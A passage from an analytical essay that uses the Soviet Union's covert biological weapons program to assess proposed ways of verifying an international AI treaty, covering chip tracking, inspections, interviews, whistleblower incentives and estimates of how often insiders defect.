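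### Following the chips

The Soviet program had no component that outsiders could have counted. Microbes multiply, and many manufacturers sell fermenters to ordinary customers. AI chips, by contrast, come through a narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the memory they use, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

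In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over several sites, which would make the size of any single building less informative. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could keep track of new chips today, because as a last resort they could halt production at the few plants that make them.

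Chips sold before a treaty took effect are a bigger problem. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how many China could set aside, if it began a year beforehand, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. A commenter on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate as 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's count. The commenter gives the group's median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is higher, presumably because the group's scenario starts later, when there are many more chips. A member of the group replied that the median does not allow for the chance of finding the project afterwards. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

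The draft treaty would at least give inspectors a baseline, which the Convention never did. Each government would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with serial numbers where possible, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. Any unregistered cluster above the limit would be a violation, regardless of what its chips were being used for.

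A rule about chips would improve on the Convention because compliance would depend on a number. Under the Convention it depends on purpose, so even huge production lines did not give Western visitors conclusive proof of a violation. But the ban on research would bring this difficulty back, since an inspector looking at a small experiment would have to decide what it was for. Scher also leaves open which research a treaty should forbid.

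### Money and surprise visits

Financial intelligence seems not to have helped expose the Soviet program, whose money moved between ministries in a closed economy. It might be more useful against a large AI project. Scher suggests looking for unusual chip rentals and hiring. At the 2025 price in the draft treaty, 10,000 H100s would cost more than $300 million, and a private company spending that much would leave records with banks and suppliers. But a state could pay from a secret budget, as Moscow did. Eight chips would cost about $250,000, which would hardly stand out in a university's accounts.

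Scher also recommends short-notice inspections modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other state cannot refuse. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that inspectors can start within 12 hours of notifying the state, though three-quarters of the treaty's executive council can vote to stop them. No government has used this right in almost thirty years.

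Twelve hours' notice would have given the Russian sites less time to prepare for the visits of 1993 and 1994, but the visitors would still have needed to know where to look. In 1991 they had relied largely on Pasechnik for that. Inspectors looking for a hidden data centre would also need a lead first, and a host government willing to let them in.

Scher proposes that an international judge issue warrants for such searches, partly to prevent local officials from tipping off the target. The host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment. This might make the scheme acceptable to governments, but it would also give a state planning to cheat a say in who issued the warrants.

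### Asking the staff

Interviews had mixed results in the Soviet case. Technical staff at Koltsovo admitted to the smallpox research, but the Soviet physicians who met Meselson persuaded him that the official account of Sverdlovsk was plausible.

Many employees could also have misled an interviewer without lying, by repeating a cover story they only suspected was false. To learn from employees who know only a little, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors show them what their employer has declared about their own work and ask whether it is accurate. An engineer who knew nothing about a secret project might still notice that the declared figures for her computers were wrong.

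Baker and colleagues admit that the value of interviews depends on how well people lie. Better lie detectors would help, but they decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology. Scher lists polygraphs among his options but notes that scientists have not established that they work for screening.

The number of people to interview would be manageable for now. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. He estimates that a criminal ban would cut effort on such research to 1–10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this speculative. The threat of prison would deter companies and academics more than people working on their government's orders.

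### Whistleblowers and asylum

Scher puts whistleblowers first among his methods for finding covert projects, and Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. A whistleblower program needs little technology, while most of their other methods would need years of development. The Soviet case also supports the emphasis on people, since Pasechnik gave Britain and the United States information that decades of photographs could not provide.

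*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, also expects human sources to become more important, because AI will make technical spying cheap while flooding the world with false information. But AI could also help the other side predict where intelligence officers will meet their agents.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what makes people come forward, using 30 cases chosen at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and covering 1978 to 2020. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, often alongside other motives, and at least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats.

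Almost all of the people in the sample knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing, which few people in Biopreparat officially did. The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded, and nearly three-quarters of the cases were American, so it can't show how many others found out something and kept quiet, or how the same people would have behaved in a closed Soviet town.

Several of the proposals would have addressed obstacles that Soviet scientists faced:

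| Obstacle in the Soviet program | Proposal for AI | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had nobody safe to tell | Regular private meetings with foreign inspectors (Baker and colleagues) | The state has to allow the meetings |
| Few could travel, and defectors feared the KGB | Asylum that extends to the family (Scher); special US visas for informants (Beri and Baker) | The person still has to get out |
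| Some say they had never heard of the Convention | Training for researchers, and public orders from leaders to report violations (Scher) | Leaders who are cheating may not mean it |
| Staff had good pay and privileges | Cash rewards (Beri and Baker) | A government may pay its staff more to stay |

Rewards for informants would need to be funded differently from those in the American scheme for financial crime, which Scher and Beri and Baker take as their model. That scheme pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, but a government caught running a secret AI project might never pay a fine.

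Asylum looks more useful. A promise of it might have encouraged some of the other scientists who travelled abroad to defect, though it would not have got Pasechnik out any sooner, because he had to wait for permission to travel. Baker and colleagues still doubt that any of these incentives would overcome a determined effort to select loyal staff and limit what each of them knows.

### How often insiders talk

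The Soviet case allows a crude estimate of how often a secret program produces a decisive defector. Pasechnik was the only one between 1975, when the Convention took effect, and the end of 1989. About 30,000 of Biopreparat's staff belonged to the weapons program. (Wasil and colleagues say that Biopreparat employed over 50,000, but that figure better fits the program as a whole.) The rate was therefore about one defector per 450,000 person-years (30,000 people working for 15 years).

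A rate estimated from a single defection is very uncertain. If defections happen at random and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent range runs from about one per 80,000 person-years to one per 18 million.

An AI project with 1,000 people that lasted five years would accumulate 5,000 person-years. A staff of 1,000 is reasonable, since Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know something, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres. The expected number of decisive defectors would be about 0.01 (range 0.0003 to 0.06), which means roughly a 1 in 90 chance of even one.

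This answer depends enormously on who is counted. Taken at face value, it means whistleblowers would almost never expose such a project.

| Basis for the rate | Person-years per defector | Expected from 1,000 people in five years |
|---|---|---|
| All 30,000 staff, one defector by 1989 | 450,000 | 0.01 |
| All 30,000 staff, four defectors by 1992 | 130,000 | 0.04 |
| Only staff cleared to know, one defector by 1989 | 3,200 | 1.6 |

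The last row assumes that the share of staff with full clearance was the same everywhere as at Vector, where 30 of 4,200 had it. That would make about 214 people in all. If everyone in the AI project knew as much as those people did, the chance of at least one decisive defector would be about four in five. The range is again very wide, because Vector may not have been typical and the estimate still rests on one man. But it seems more sensible to count only the people who knew the secret and leave out those who could only guess at it.

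An engineer training a very large model would probably understand the work better than a technician growing bacteria at Biopreparat, who could believe it was defensive. But the engineer still might not object, since the government could say that its rival was cheating, as the KGB said of the United States.

AI researchers also move between companies and countries far more easily than Soviet scientists could. Three of the four known defectors left only after the Soviet Union collapsed, which suggests that closed borders had limited earlier defections. A government that started a covert project could stop its staff from leaving the country, but their former colleagues abroad might notice that they had stopped travelling and publishing. Scher recommends monitoring the open scientific literature, as nuclear inspectors do.

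The staff might also shrink. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. If 100 people could do the work of 1,000, the expected number of defectors in every row would fall by a factor of ten. Some people would remain, including managers and those who look after the machines. Baker and colleagues mention that AI systems that do engineering work could be trained to refuse forbidden work and report it, but the people in charge could decide not to train them that way.

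Even a very secret project would need people other than its scientists. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any such project, and notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 at its peak. A superintelligence project would involve many outsiders if it had to build its own large data centre, but not if it could use a small existing cluster.

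### Fifteen years against six months

The Soviet Union kept the full extent of its program secret for over fourteen years after the Convention took effect. Britain and the United States then took more than six months to debrief Pasechnik and deliver a protest. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A delay like the one before the protest could therefore be as long as the leading country's entire advantage in AI.

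The whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied acted much faster than anyone in Biopreparat, but the wrongdoing they reported had typically gone on for about three years by then. In that time, a project with 10,000 chips could nearly finish a training run of 10^27 operations.

The signs that inspectors look for may also become harder to detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability threefold each year. A task that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in two years, and satellites might no longer find the building that houses them. In a little over four years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22, the threshold below which the draft treaty requires no approval or monitoring. A single breakthrough can bring much of this reduction at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language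 models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

Scher and colleagues want to ban research partly to stop this decline. If the ban worked, a government that cheated would have to make its own progress, and it would not have to hurry, because no one else would be advancing. A slower project would give inspectors more time and more chances to hear from an insider. If the ban failed, the project could be faster and smaller. Inspectors would also find the research ban the hardest part of the treaty to check.

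### Whether verification is essential

Wasil and colleagues compared five international arrangements, including the Convention, and concluded that "verification mechanisms are essential". They write that the Convention's lack of verification undermined it and allowed the Soviet breach to go undetected. They expect an AI agreement to need effective verification as a foundation.

The Soviet case supports them on detection, with some qualification. Western governments strongly suspected a violation well before 1989 but could not convince sceptics. A right to inspect would have given them better evidence than émigrés' stories, though inspections might not have settled the matter, as the visits of the 1990s showed.

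Exposing the program did much less to bring about compliance. Soviet leaders kept denying it after the protest of May 1990, and the British and American governments believed that parts of it continued even after Yeltsin banned it. The collapse of the Soviet Union and the loss of state funding probably shrank Biopreparat more than exposure did.

But the prospect of inspection made the Politburo want the stockpiles gone in 1986, and officials eventually destroyed them. This is perhaps the best Soviet evidence for Wasil and colleagues' lesson, although they do not mention it. It also shows the limits of the lesson, because the army delayed for years and much of the production capacity, which was easier to explain to inspectors, survived.

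Wasil and colleagues' other cases support the same conclusion. An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, and years of sanctions and negotiation led to an agreement that limited the program, until the United States withdrew in 2018. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the ban on them. Inspectors investigated, and the other members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council. Russia also stopped allowing inspections under its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. In each case, other governments learned through verification what was happening, or that they could no longer check, and what followed depended on how much they were willing to do about it.

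Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement is difficult and often depends on other institutions. Their lesson is sound if it means that verification is necessary between rivals who distrust each other as much as the United States and China do, but it should not be taken to mean that verification is enough.

Most AI proposals cover how to detect a violation in more detail than how to respond to one. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and identify the response as a gap. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and escalating to disrupting the project if those fail. In 1980, the US government had no plan for a Soviet denial over Sverdlovsk. With a lead of only six months to protect, governments would have to agree on how to respond to an AI violation before they found one.
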